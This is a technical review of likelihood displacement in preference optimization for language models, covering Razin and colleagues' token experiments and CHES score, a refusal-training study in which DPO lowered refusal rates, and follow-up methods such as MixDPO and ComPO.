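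Another test, which changed the source of the rejected captions, also casts doubt on the role of easy negatives. In the main experiments, a GPT-4 model wrote these captions by slightly altering correct ones. In this test, they came from beam search, which looks for a model's most likely outputs. CW-DPO led DPO by 5.4 points with the GPT-4 captions and by 5.3 with the beam search captions. Zhang and colleagues argue that beam search produces more easy negatives because its captions are often simple or repetitive. But such captions are likely under the model that wrote them, so the cooling weight should have had little effect on them, at least early in training. The similar leads suggest that much of CW-DPO's advantage does not depend on suppressing unlikely responses.

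## Why training on "No" over "Never" can produce "Yes"

Razin and colleagues found that the chosen token can lose probability even when both responses are single tokens after the same prompt, a setting in which the squeezing effect cancels out. They also found that a token with the opposite meaning sometimes gains probability instead.

### One prompt and two tokens

Their prompts came from Persona, a dataset of statements that probe a model's character. Each prompt asks whether the model would make a given statement, and the model answers with one token. They ran one epoch of SFT on 1,000 statements about whether the ends justify the means. The labels were words like "No", "Never" and "Maybe" for statements expressing the view that they do, and words like "Yes" and "Sure" for the rest.

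For each pair of tokens, they then ran DPO ten times, each time on a different single prompt for 100 steps with β at 0.1. They kept only the runs in which the loss fell at every step, which excludes unstable training as the explanation. In the table, "largest fall" is the biggest drop in the chosen token's probability between any two steps. All figures are averages over runs.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall | Change from start to step 100 | Gaining tokens with another meaning |
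|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | +0.18 | None |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Under +0.02 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | +0.71 | None |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | +0.84 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Under +0.02 | None |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | +0.86 | Maybe, No, Never |

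For four of the six pairs, the chosen token was more probable after 100 steps than before DPO, so its probability had either dipped and recovered or risen and then lost only part of the gain. Only the other two pairs could meet the definition of likelihood displacement over the whole run. Razin and colleagues count any fall as displacement in their theory, because the loss decreases throughout and any moment can therefore be the starting point.

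The rise of "Yes" was also brief. In OLMo-1B, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average after five steps of training on "No" over "Never", and it was among the top three gainers in all eight stable runs. By step 25 it had dropped out of the top three, and " no" (with a space in front, which makes it a separate token from "No" and "no") had gained 0.90. Longer training moved the probability to another spelling of the chosen answer. OLMo-1B is the clearest case but not typical, since tokens with another meaning were among the top gainers in only one or two runs of each of the other two models, and only early on.

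Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment on models without SFT. The largest falls ranged from 0.10 to 0.99. OLMo-1B no longer shifted toward "Yes", but Gemma-2B did. After five steps, "Yes" was a top gainer in seven of ten runs, with an average gain of 0.40, before "No" took over. The researchers also replaced DPO with IPO, which pulls the gap toward a fixed target. In OLMo-1B, "No" again fell from 0.88 to 0.01, and the probability went first to "Yes" and then to " no". For the other five pairs, the largest fall under IPO was between 0.01 and 0.25.

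These results show that the probability of the preferred response can fall without several of the causes proposed earlier. It can fall without other training examples, later tokens in the response or SFT. It can also fall without limited capacity, since a model with 8 billion parameters can easily fit one preference. Any of these factors may still make a fall worse.

### The hidden embedding as a free parameter

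To explain the fall, Razin and colleagues used a simplification called the unconstrained features model. A real network computes a text's hidden embedding h through many layers of weights. The simplified model drops those layers and treats each text's h as a list of numbers that training can adjust directly. Its only other parameters are the unembeddings.

*Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) and *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) use the same model to study the arrangement that embeddings approach after long training. Both justify the model by assuming that the network is expressive enough to produce any embedding. This justification is weaker for Razin and colleagues, who use the model to describe individual updates, because a network that can produce any embedding may still reach it through very different updates from the model's.

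Write W_y for the unembedding of token y, so that its logit is W_y·h, and W̄ for the average of all unembeddings weighted by the tokens' probabilities. The gradient of log p_y with respect to h is W_y − W̄. In the DPO update, the two copies of W̄ cancel, which leaves

Δh = C (W_c − W_r),

with C as in the gradient entanglement formulas. The hidden embedding moves toward the chosen token's unembedding and away from the rejected one's. This changes the logit of every token y by C times its alignment with that direction,

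a_y = W_y·(W_c − W_r).

One of the two theorems shows that, among all tokens other than the chosen and rejected ones, those with the highest alignment gain the most log-probability. Training the unembeddings as well doesn't affect this ranking, because it changes the log-probability of every token except the chosen and rejected ones by the same amount.

The other theorem concerns the chosen token. When only h moves, the chosen log-probability changes by

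C (a_c − ā),

where ā is the average alignment of all tokens, weighted by probability. The chosen token therefore loses probability when its own alignment is below this average. The rejected token cannot cause this, because its alignment is always lower than the chosen token's, by ‖W_c − W_r‖². The cause must be some third token with a higher alignment than the chosen one. This happens more easily if the chosen and rejected unembeddings point in similar directions, because subtracting W_r then removes much of what W_c contributed.

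### An example in two dimensions

Suppose the unembeddings are (−1, 0.2) for "No", (−1.5, 0) for "Never" and (1, 0.5) for "Yes", with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The first coordinate roughly separates negative answers from positive ones, and "Never" is further toward the negative end than "No". The update direction is

W_No − W_Never = (0.5, 0.2),

so moving away from "Never" means moving toward "Yes". The alignments are −0.46 for "No", −0.75 for "Never" and 0.60 for "Yes", and their weighted average is −0.383. If h moves by exactly this vector, the log-probabilities change, to first order, by about −0.08 for "No", −0.37 for "Never" and +0.98 for "Yes".

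The table gives exact probabilities as h moves further in the same direction:

| Multiple of W_No − W_Never | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.688 | 0.064 | 0.248 |
| 2 | 0.474 | 0.033 | 0.493 |
| 4 | 0.103 | 0.004 | 0.893 |

"No" becomes more probable relative to "Never" in every row, so the DPO loss keeps improving while the model switches to "Yes".

The same calculation may explain why " no" later replaced "Yes" in OLMo-1B. As h keeps moving in one direction, a token's probability relative to the others grows exponentially with its alignment. A token with a higher alignment will therefore eventually overtake one that started out more likely. This would explain the change if " no" started out less likely than "Yes" but had a higher alignment.

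Razin and colleagues support their explanation by splitting W_c − W_r into a part along the chosen token's unembedding and a part at right angles to it. The second part can raise tokens that have nothing to do with the chosen one. For "No" over "Never", the two parts have lengths of 1.62 and 2.26 in OLMo-1B, and 0.16 and 3.14 in Gemma-2B. The second part was longer for all six pairs, including the three "Yes" over "No" pairs, where the tokens that gained notably were other spellings of "Yes". The measure therefore doesn't separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. A more direct test, which they do not report, would be to compute the alignment of every token and compare it with how much that token gained.

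### Moving one part or both

The result that a single chosen token always gains when the hidden embedding is frozen may seem to contradict all this. It describes only one part of the update. When both h and the unembeddings can move, the change is

Δlog p_c ≈ C [ (a_c − ā) + (1 − p_c + p_r) ‖h‖² ].

The first term comes from moving the hidden embedding and can have either sign, while the second comes from moving the unembeddings and is never negative. Freezing the hidden embedding, h, removes the first term, so the chosen token's probability cannot fall. When responses are single tokens, therefore, only the hidden embedding's part of the gradients can make Yuan and colleagues' gradient condition fail for the chosen response.

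The outcome depends on which term is larger in magnitude, and the probabilities alone don't determine this. In the example, the first term is −0.077 and the second is 0.3‖h‖². To give the stated probabilities, h must be about (−4.2, 20.8), so ‖h‖² is about 450 and the second term is about 135. If both parts trained at the same rate, "No" would gain probability. If every unembedding were ten times longer and h ten times shorter, the logits and probabilities would be the same, but the terms would be −7.7 and 1.35, and "No" would lose probability.

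### How far the assumption carries

Razin and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only the change at a single moment and leaves out the network's architecture. The formula allows a rough check of how much that matters. Let D be the largest distance between the chosen token's unembedding and that of any other token. The first term can outweigh the second only if

‖h‖² < D ‖W_c − W_r‖.

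In OLMo-1B, the hidden embedding has 2,048 entries, and a final normalization step gives it a squared length of about 2,048. Based on the reported lengths, the unembeddings of "No" and "Never" are about 2.8 apart, so D would have to exceed 700. The unembeddings of "Yes" and "No" are only about 2.5 apart. Taken literally, with the same learning rate for both parts, the free-embedding model predicts that "No" gains probability, but in the experiment "No" lost nearly all of its probability.

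The likely reason is that a real network moves its hidden embedding much further than the simplified model does. All the weights in the earlier layers change at once, and their effects on h add up. To first order, plain gradient descent gives

Δh ≈ C K (W_c − W_r),

where the matrix K combines the influence of all those weights. The free-embedding model replaces K with the identity matrix.

The choice of optimizer supports the same conclusion. Razin and colleagues used RMSProp, which, like Adam, rescales each weight's update. With its usual settings, it moves a weight by at most ten times the learning rate per step, or 10^−6 in these DPO runs. After five steps, changes to OLMo-1B's unembeddings could have shifted a logit by only about 0.01. By then the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40, which requires a shift more than a hundred times larger. Almost all of the change must therefore have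 come through the hidden embedding. The frozen-embedding result is correct, but it covers only the unembedding changes, which had little effect here.

The other theorem, about which tokens gain probability, may be more robust, because the same tokens still gain the most if K mainly changes the update's length. If K also changes its direction, other tokens can gain instead, and the theorem no longer identifies them.

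The simplified model also leaves out most of the interaction between prompts, since training on one prompt affects another only through the unembeddings they share. Razin and colleagues show that even this limited interaction can lower a chosen token's probability when the two preferences do not contradict each other. Suppose that "No" is the chosen token for one prompt and that another pair prefers "Sure" over "Perhaps". If the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.05 and "Perhaps" 0.01 after the first prompt, then raising the logit of "Sure" reduces the probability of "No" more than lowering the logit of "Perhaps" increases it. This requires the hidden embeddings of the two prompts to have a positive inner product, and in all three models every pair of these prompts did.

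In a real network, the earlier layers are shared too, so an update for one prompt also changes the hidden embeddings of other prompts. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* reports that the gradient from one pair affects responses with related meanings in other pairs.

*ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) measured how preference training shifts the final hidden embeddings and found that the shift had nearly the same direction across responses. In each of six runs, the shifts for 900 rejected responses had a median cosine above 0.97 with the average shift. The shifts for chosen and rejected responses had cosines of 0.83 to 0.996 with each other. The free-embedding model instead predicts a separate shift for each text that depends on its own chosen and rejected tokens. In four runs where the models ended up repeating a single token or word,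 the common shift had a cosine of at most 0.16 with the direction that widens the gap between responses.

These measurements fit the last step of Razin and colleagues' argument better, which is that a shift in the hidden embedding raises the logits of tokens whose unembeddings align with it, even unlikely ones. One Llama-2-7B model ended up repeating "textt", a token it had originally ranked far down its vocabulary. When Li and colleagues added only the common shift to the original model's hidden embeddings, the token that later took over became the most likely one at nearly every position they tested. Using only the trained unembeddings almost never had this effect. This agrees with the estimate for OLMo-1B that most of the effect comes from the hidden embedding.

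Most of these runs used a loss that pushes much harder than DPO. The researchers estimate that it keeps widening the log-probability gap until it reaches about 42 per token, compared with 0.3 for DPO at β = 0.1. When they trained Llama-2-7B with ordinary DPO, the common shift still appeared, but its length was 14, compared with 84 under the stronger loss. Even with three times as much training, the length reached only 44, and no single token became dominant.

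## Predicting which pairs cause the loss: the CHES score

The free-embedding model also applies to responses of many tokens. For these, Razin and colleagues derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Developers can compute it for each pair before training to find the pairs most likely to lower the probability of their own chosen responses.

### From the gradient comparison to the score

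The derivation starts from the gradient entanglement condition. An update on a pair lowers its chosen response when g_c·g_r is larger than ‖g_c‖². Write h_k for the hidden embedding from which the model predicts the k-th token of the chosen response, and u_k for the logit gradient e_y − p at that token. Write h′_j and u′_j for the same quantities in the rejected response. Training the unembeddings then contributes a double sum over tokens to each side:

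g_c·g_r: Σ_k Σ_j (u_k·u′_j)(h_k·h′_j)

‖g_c‖²: Σ_k Σ_l (u_k·u_l)(h_k·h_l).

The first factor in each term is a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's predictions at the two positions. The second factor measures how similar the hidden embeddings are there. Razin and colleagues set every coefficient to one, which lets the double sums factor. With H_c and H_r for the sums of the hidden embeddings over the chosen and rejected response, the result is

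CHES = H_c·H_r − ‖H_c‖².

This has the same form as g_c·g_r − ‖g_c‖², with summed embeddings in place of gradients. Computing it takes one pass of the data through the model and no gradients. The table works it out for a chosen sum of (3, 1):

| Rejected sum | H_c·H_r | ‖H_c‖² | CHES |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| (3, 1) | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| (1, 3) | 6 | 10 | −4 |

Despite its name, the score differs from ordinary measures of similarity. It is 0 when the two sums are identical and positive when the rejected sum points the same way as the chosen sum but is longer. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in the first row changes the score from 3 to 13 − 17 = −4. As with gradients, the score is positive only if the two sums point in similar directions and the rejected sum is longer.

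The theorem also has terms that come from moving the hidden embeddings. One is the effect of the first differing token, which works as in the "No" over "Never" example. The others can only raise the chosen response's probability, because the simplified model gives each later text its own embedding, which the rejected response does not use. CHES leaves out all of these terms, so the chosen response's probability need not start to fall exactly at a score of zero. Razin and colleagues use the score only to rank pairs.

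"Unintentional Unalignment" justifies setting the coefficients to one by computing them for OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on pairs from UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, where over 69% were positive on average. CHES may still count a sizable minority with the wrong sign, and it ignores the size of the coefficients. The coefficient of a token with itself is the squared norm of its logit gradient. In the earlier example, this was 0.02 for a token with probability 0.9 and 1.80 for one with probability 0.01, but CHES gives both tokens the same weight.

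A related theorem suggests that these weights matter. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) studies GRPO for models that call tools, and identifies two factors that can make the probability of correct responses rise less or even fall. One is similarity between the embeddings of correct and incorrect responses, which CHES measures. The other is a low probability of the incorrect responses, which increases their coefficients. CHES does not include this second factor.

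The derivation also relies on changes to the unembeddings, which had little effect in the single-token runs with OLMo-1B. The score may still work because similar inner products appear in other layers. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum, over tokens, of the layer's input multiplied by an error signal, so the inner product of two such gradients also depends on how similar the inputs are. If texts with similar final embeddings also have similar activations in earlier layers, CHES partly reflects the effect of updating those layers too. The theorem does not establish this, so the case for the score depends on experiments.

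### Ranking pairs by score

Razin and colleagues took 5,000 random pairs from UltraFeedback and 9,691 human-labeled pairs from AlpacaFarm. For each model, they scored every pair and formed five subsets of 512 pairs each, centered on the 0th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles of the score. They then trained the model separately on each subset for one epoch of DPO (16 updates) at β = 0.1, and measured how much the average log-probability of that subset's chosen responses changed.

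On UltraFeedback, the order of the five results matched the order of the scores exactly in every model tested. The chosen responses became more likely in the lowest-scoring subset and much less likely in the highest-scoring one. A random ranking of five subsets would have a 1 in 120 chance of matching exactly. The pattern also held on AlpacaFarm, with IPO instead of DPO, and at learning rates five times as high or half as high.

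They repeated the procedure with two other measures of similarity. One was edit distance adjusted for length, since Pal and colleagues had linked small edits to the fall in the chosen responses' probability. The other was the inner product of the hidden embeddings at the end of the two responses. Neither measure predicted the fall. The chosen responses gained probability in almost all of these subsets, and the few losses were minor. In a run this short, training on an ordinary mix of UltraFeedback pairs therefore seems to raise the probability of the chosen responses, and the steep falls occur when training concentrates on the pairs that CHES ranks highest.

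Real training mixes pairs with high and low scores, and updates on one pair also affect others. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* concludes from this spillover that treating preference pairs as independent has limits. CHES scores each pair separately, so it can miss a pair that is harmless alone but lowers the probability of the chosen responses to related prompts. The ranking experiment doesn't test for this, because it groups pairs by score and reports only the average for each group.

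### How much of the score is length

Razin and colleagues noticed that the rejected response is often the longer one in pairs with high CHES scores, while the chosen response is often longer in pairs with low scores. They trace this to the embeddings of current models. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings of different responses are positive, so a longer response adds more positive terms to its side of the formula.

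An extreme case shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that every hidden embedding equals the same vector v, and that the chosen and rejected responses have L_c and L_r tokens. Then

CHES = L_c (L_r − L_c) ‖v‖²,

and the score depends on the lengths alone. For a given rejected response, it is highest when the chosen response is half as long. It is lowest when a long chosen response meets a very short rejected one. The examples that Razin and colleagues print from the ten highest and ten lowest scores fit this formula well:

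| Model | Prompt | Score | Chosen tokens | Rejected tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Tutorial for a fishtail braid | High | 268 | 564 |
| Llama-3-8B | Word problem about birdhouses | High | 210 | 425 |
| OLMo-1B | Airplane seating chart | Low | 483 | 93 |
| Llama-3-8B | Recipe for crab bisque | Low | 508 | 16 |

In both high-scoring pairs, the chosen response is almost exactly half as long as the rejected one. These few examples from the extremes suggest that length determines much of the score at either end of the ranking, but they can't show how much it matters in the middle.

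This complicates the ranking experiment, because neither of the competing measures reflects the difference in length as CHES does. CHES may have outperformed them because it captures similarity better or because it also captures length. Ranking the pairs by L_c (L_r − L_c) would help separate these explanations, but Razin and colleagues do not report this test. Length could also be a real cause of the fall in the chosen response's probability. The gradient of a response is a sum over its tokens, so a longer rejected response tends to have a larger gradient, which is one of the two conditions for that fall.

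For filtering data, however, a score that mostly selects by length would bias the model toward long or short answers. Razin and colleagues therefore defined a length-normalized version, which replaces each sum with an average:

normalized CHES = (H_c/L_c)·(H_r/L_r) − ‖H_c/L_c‖².

In the example with sums (3, 1) and (4, 1), the normalized score is 0.75 if both responses have two tokens. If the rejected response instead has three tokens, its average shrinks and the normalized score drops to −0.33, although the original score is 3 in both cases.

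The normalized CHES score corresponds to the SimPO update, which divides each response's summed token gradients by its length. This update lowers the probability of the chosen response when g_c·g_r/L_r is larger than ‖g_c‖²/L_c, and dividing both sides by L_c gives the same comparison as the normalized score. The DPO update sums token gradients without dividing by length, so normalizing the score for DPO loses some theoretical support but gives a filter with less length bias.

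### Refusal training that made models comply

Razin and colleagues used the normalized score in an experiment on safety training. They took 435 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether models refuse, and used 85% of them for training. The two models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already refused most of these requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labeled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. Refusals were preferred to non-refusals. If both responses had the same label, a reward model chose the preferred one. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals.

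Each model then trained on its own pairs with DPO for one epoch, with β = 0.1. The only aim was to make the models refuse more often, but their refusal rates on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The rates on the test prompts fell by similar amounts. After training, the models complied with some requests for which they had previously written two refusals.

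The researchers compared three ways to prevent this:

- **Filtering:** they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest normalized CHES scores, about 18 pairs.
- **An SFT term:** they trained on all pairs but added a reward for the chosen response to the loss.
- **Human-labeled pairs:** they replaced the models' own responses with responses from other models that came with the benchmark. A refusal was always the chosen response and a non-refusal the rejected one.

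All three prevented the drop in refusals, and filtering raised the refusal rate more than the SFT term did. The table shows how the average log-probability of the chosen responses changed, averaged over three runs:

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on human-labeled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 |

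After filtering, the chosen responses still lost a great deal of probability, only 23% less than without filtering in Gemma-2B-IT and 42% less in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The SFT term stopped this likelihood displacement but raised refusals less than filtering did. The size of the fall is therefore a poor guide to the harm, which depends on which responses gain the lost probability. When the rejected response complies with the request, the update pushes the model away from complying, so the probability that one refusal loses can go to other refusals. When both responses are refusals, the update pushes down features that refusals share. IPO produced the same pattern in these log-probabilities.

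This explanation does not cover every pair. Razin and colleagues also trained the models separately on pairs of two refusals and on pairs of two non-refusals. In both cases, the chosen responses lost probability and refusal rates dropped. When neither response is a refusal, the chosen response complies with the request, so its loss of probability does not explain why refusals became rarer.

The normalized scores ranked the pairs much as a person would, with pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tending to score higher than pairs with one of each. In this experiment, a developer could probably have built a similar filter from the refusal labels alone. CHES would be more useful for data without such labels, where nobody knows in advance which difference between the responses matters.

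Filtering also reduced the amount of training. With the reported batch size of 32, one epoch is 12 updates on the full set but only one on 18 pairs. Less training could explain why refusals did not drop, but not why they became more common. Training on a random 5% of the pairs would have measured this effect, but Razin and colleagues do not report that control. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs by score worked about as well as keeping 5%, but refusals dropped again with larger shares.

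The learning rate matters for the other comparisons. For DPO on the models' own pairs, the researchers tried five learning rates and chose the highest at which the loss still fell over the epoch. This was 50 times the rate in the ranking experiment, so a lower rate might do less damage. They used the same rule for the human-labeled pairs and arrived at a rate one-fifth as high, which may explain some of those pairs' advantage.

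### Keeping the difficult pairs

Filtering out a pair also discards any useful training signal in it. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, argue that pairs with similar quality ratings are harmful under DPO but useful for SFT. Their method, MixDPO, first runs DPO on the pairs with clearly different ratings, from the largest difference to the smallest. It then runs SFT on the chosen responses of the remaining pairs. On UltraFeedback, they treated pairs whose ratings differed by less than 0.5 as difficult, which covered 7,387 of about 61,000 pairs.

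They also ran an independent test of CHES filtering. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions. A judge model compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo, and the length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward longer answers.

| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 3.73% | 10.19% |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.37% | 16.77% |
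| DPO, keeping 90% of pairs by CHES | 8.13% | 13.91% |
| DPO, keeping 50% of pairs by CHES | 6.16% | 11.93% |
| MixDPO | 14.42% | 36.65% |

CHES filtering produced a worse model than plain DPO, and stricter filtering made the model even worse. The raw win rate for plain DPO has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, so the decline from removing 10% of the pairs could be noise, but the decline from removing half is less likely to be. Pang and colleagues used a plain DPO model released by another group, which may have trained it with different settings. They also do not mention length normalization. If they used the original CHES score, they mostly removed pairs with long rejected responses, which could have affected the length and quality of the model's answers. The test measures answer quality, but they do not report log-probabilities for these runs, so it is unclear whether filtering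 kept the chosen responses from becoming less likely.

Scoring also took a lot of compute. Computing CHES for 60,000 pairs took 50 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, while training on the whole dataset took about 40 minutes.

MixDPO's advantage is large, but it depends on how difficult pairs are identified and does not hold on every benchmark. Raising the threshold for difficult pairs from 0.5 to 1 lowered the length-controlled win rate from 14.42% to 6.48%, and a threshold of 1.5 lowered it to 3.80%, about the level of the model before DPO. When Pang and colleagues swapped the most difficult 10% of pairs with the next most difficult 10% to simulate rating errors, the win rate fell to 8.72%, below plain DPO. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder prompts, MixDPO scored 16.6% with Llama-3-8B, compared with 20.4% for plain DPO.

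Similar ratings also do not imply similar embeddings. Two unrelated answers can be equally good, and two nearly identical solutions can differ in correctness. When Pang and colleagues picked the difficult pairs by the distance between embeddings from a separate model, MixDPO reached only 8.75%. The answers in pairs with similar ratings even tended to be slightly further apart in that model's embeddings. MixDPO's success is therefore evidence for using SFT on pairs with close ratings, but it provides little evidence about what to do with pairs that have high CHES scores.

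*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* proposes another way to use difficult pairs, called comparison-based preference optimization (ComPO). It selects pairs whose two responses have log-probabilities within 3 of each other under the reference model. After ordinary DPO on the other pairs, ComPO handles the selected ones as follows:

1. It makes 1,600 to 1,800 small random changes to the model's output layer, one at a time.
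2. For each change, it checks whether the chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely.
3. It combines the changes into one update, toward those that passed the check and away from those that failed, and applies only the largest entries.
4. It skips the update if no more than 20% of the changes passed.

DPO accepts any step that widens the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities, even if both fall. ComPO's check counts a step that lowers both as a failure. In one run on a single pair with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, both log-probabilities moved in the intended direction, but the changes were tiny. The chosen response's rose from −46.761 to −46.728, and the rejected response's fell from −47.410 to −47.520.

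The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. These win rates and the MixDPO results come from different judges, so they are not comparable.

| Model | DPO on all pairs | DPO without the close pairs | Then ComPO on 100 close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Base | 9.71% | 9.41% | 11.66% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 24.14% | 23.89% | 26.17% |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 4.14% | 4.28% | 5.39% |
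| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32.59% | 32.92% | 35.79% |

Dropping the close pairs changed the win rate by at most 0.33 points, while using them through ComPO added 1.1 to 2.9 points. On Arena-Hard, however, Mistral-7B-Instruct fell from 14.4% with DPO to 10.5% with ComPO, possibly because its answers were shorter, according to the paper. Gains on newer models were smaller. Adding the basic version of ComPO after DPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 15.28% to 16.20% for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 38.30% to 40.00% for Gemma-3-4B-it.

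The close pairs do not seem to have done much harm under DPO. Mistral-7B-Instruct reached 27.03% after DPO on all pairs followed by ComPO, compared with 27.14% when DPO skipped the close pairs. This is only weak evidence against CHES filtering, because the paper selects pairs by how probable the responses are, and two texts with nothing in common can be equally probable. The paper suggests that CHES might separate the pairs more accurately but does not test this.

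Both papers measure general helpfulness. Razin and colleagues suggested that displacement may often be benign there, since DPO and similar methods have worked well for general instruction following. They left open whether CHES filtering would help in that setting, and the results so far suggest that it does not. There is more reason to filter in training like the refusal experiment, where lost probability can go to responses that do the opposite of what developers want.

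### Larger models and mathematical solutions

Independent tests of CHES are scarce. The comparison by Pang and colleagues covers one model with 8 billion parameters and one dataset of general instructions. There seem to be no published tests on larger models or on datasets of mathematical solutions. Work on reinforcement learning has extended the idea. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports that correct answers can gain very little probability under GRPO or even lose some, and calls this lazy likelihood displacement. It compares this to the problem in DPO, but its definition also includes cases where the probability rises slightly.

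Mathematics would be an especially informative test of filtering because, as Razin and colleagues point out, almost any displacement is catastrophic when only a few responses are correct. But filtering could also remove the pairs that a model most needs. The birdhouse problem, one of the ten highest-scoring pairs for Llama-3-8B, is to work out what a builder will charge for two birdhouses. A filter based on the original score would discard this pair among the first, even though the chosen response works out the costs and reaches the correct answer of $32, while the rejected one sets up a series of meaningless proportions.

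## Responses the model writes itself, and reasoning problems

On Ren and Sutherland's account, on-policy training should cause less squeezing than off-policy training, because a model seldom generates text to which it assigns very low probability. Chosen responses can still lose probability in other ways, because on-policy sampling doesn't make the two responses in a pair any less alike. Chosen responses lost probability in the on-policy refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues and, to a small extent, in the on-policy runs of the 3D-properties study.

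### What sampling guarantees about tokens

Sampling rarely picks an unlikely token at any one position, but a long response has many positions. Suppose that at each position, the tokens with a probability below 0.01 have a combined probability of 2%. A response of 500 tokens will then contain ten of them on average, even if its typical token is very likely. If the response is used as a rejected response, these unlikely tokens will have some of the largest gradients.

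On average, though, the rare strong pushes and the frequent weak ones can balance. Take again the words "tea", "coffee", "water" and "ink", with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01. A negative gradient on "ink" raises "tea" sharply, but the model writes "ink" only once in a hundred samples. It writes "tea" in seventy of them, and a negative gradient on "tea" lowers it. If every sampled word received a negative gradient of the same size, the average change in the logits would be proportional to

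Σ_y p_y (p − e_y) = p − p = 0.

*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same fact for whole responses, where the average of ∇log π over exact samples from the model is zero.

However, rejected responses are selected for being worse, so they are not a random sample. Suppose that "tea" and "coffee" are correct and that training penalizes only "water" and "ink", each time the model writes them. With s = 1, the four logits change by +0.070, +0.020, −0.081 and −0.009 on average. To first order, the log-probability of "tea" rises by 0.024 and that of "coffee" falls by 0.026. So squeezing still occurs with on-policy sampling, though in a weaker form, and here it lowers the probability of a correct answer that no update targeted. The combined probability of the two correct words still rises by 0.012.

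The balance also requires fresh samples. DPO usually trains on a fixed set of pairs, so it keeps penalizing rejected responses even after the model has become very unlikely to write them.

### DPO on a model's own mistakes

Cai and colleagues directly compared on-policy and off-policy rejected responses. They trained Qwen2.5 models with SFT on 75,752 programming solutions by GPT-4o, then with DPO for one epoch (β = 0.1) on 24,248 other problems. The chosen response was always a GPT-4o solution that passed the tests. Only the source of the rejected program varied, and every rejected program failed at least one test.

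The table shows results for the 14B model. The second column is the average log-probability per token of the rejected programs just before DPO. The third is the average change in the chosen response's log-probability, measured on 512 problems. The last three are success rates in percent on 5,000 new problems, first for the model's greedy answer (made by picking the most likely token at each step), then averaged over four sampled answers, and finally counting a problem as solved if at least one of the four succeeds.

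| Source of rejected programs | Log-probability per token | Change in chosen | Greedy | Average of four | At least one of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO, SFT only | | | 61.7 | 60.2 | 72.4 |
| The model after SFT (on-policy) | −0.087 | −6.8 | 63.3 | 58.2 | 73.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.221 | −8.8 | 64.4 | 61.6 | 73.1 |
| The 14B model before SFT | −0.226 | −8.2 | 62.0 | 59.6 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.268 | −10.9 | 63.6 | 62.0 | 73.2 |
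| Qwen2.5-3B | −0.292 | −10.2 | 64.3 | 62.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.385 | −6.7 | 64.2 | 62.5 | 73.5 |

The chosen responses lost probability whichever source the rejected programs came from. Excluding the 0.5B model, whose programs were much longer than the others, the chosen responses lost less probability when the rejected programs were more likely, roughly as the squeezing account predicts. With on-policy rejected programs, the average fall was smaller, but the chosen response still lost probability on about 95% of the problems, compared with 87.5% when the 3B model wrote the rejected programs.

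The success rates also suggest that the on-policy run involved little squeezing. DPO on the model's own mistakes improved its greedy answers and its chance of succeeding at least once in four tries, but made the average sample worse. A flatter distribution would produce this pattern, and negative gradients on likely tokens flatten a distribution. In all four model sizes that Cai and colleagues tested, from 7B to 72B, the gap between the last two columns was largest for on-policy rejected programs. Chosen responses can apparently lose probability even while predictions spread out.

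Cai and colleagues attribute the weak average to rejected responses that are almost correct. Suppose a correct program returns max(xs), the largest number in a list. If the rejected program returns min(xs), training teaches the model to prefer the largest number over the smallest. A rejected program that returns max(0, max(xs)) fails only on lists of negative numbers. It also computes the maximum, so in the researchers' simplified model the opposing effects on that shared feature cancel, and the update only discourages the extra zero.

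They also drew eight programs per problem from each source and trained on either the likelier or the less likely ones. Training on the less likely ones gave a better model for all five sources. With the 1.5B source, the average success rate was 63.1%, compared with 61.9% for the likelier ones. Even the less likely programs were not extremely unlikely, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the evidence against "easy negatives". The typical token had a probability of about 0.61 in the less likely set and 0.79 in the likelier one.

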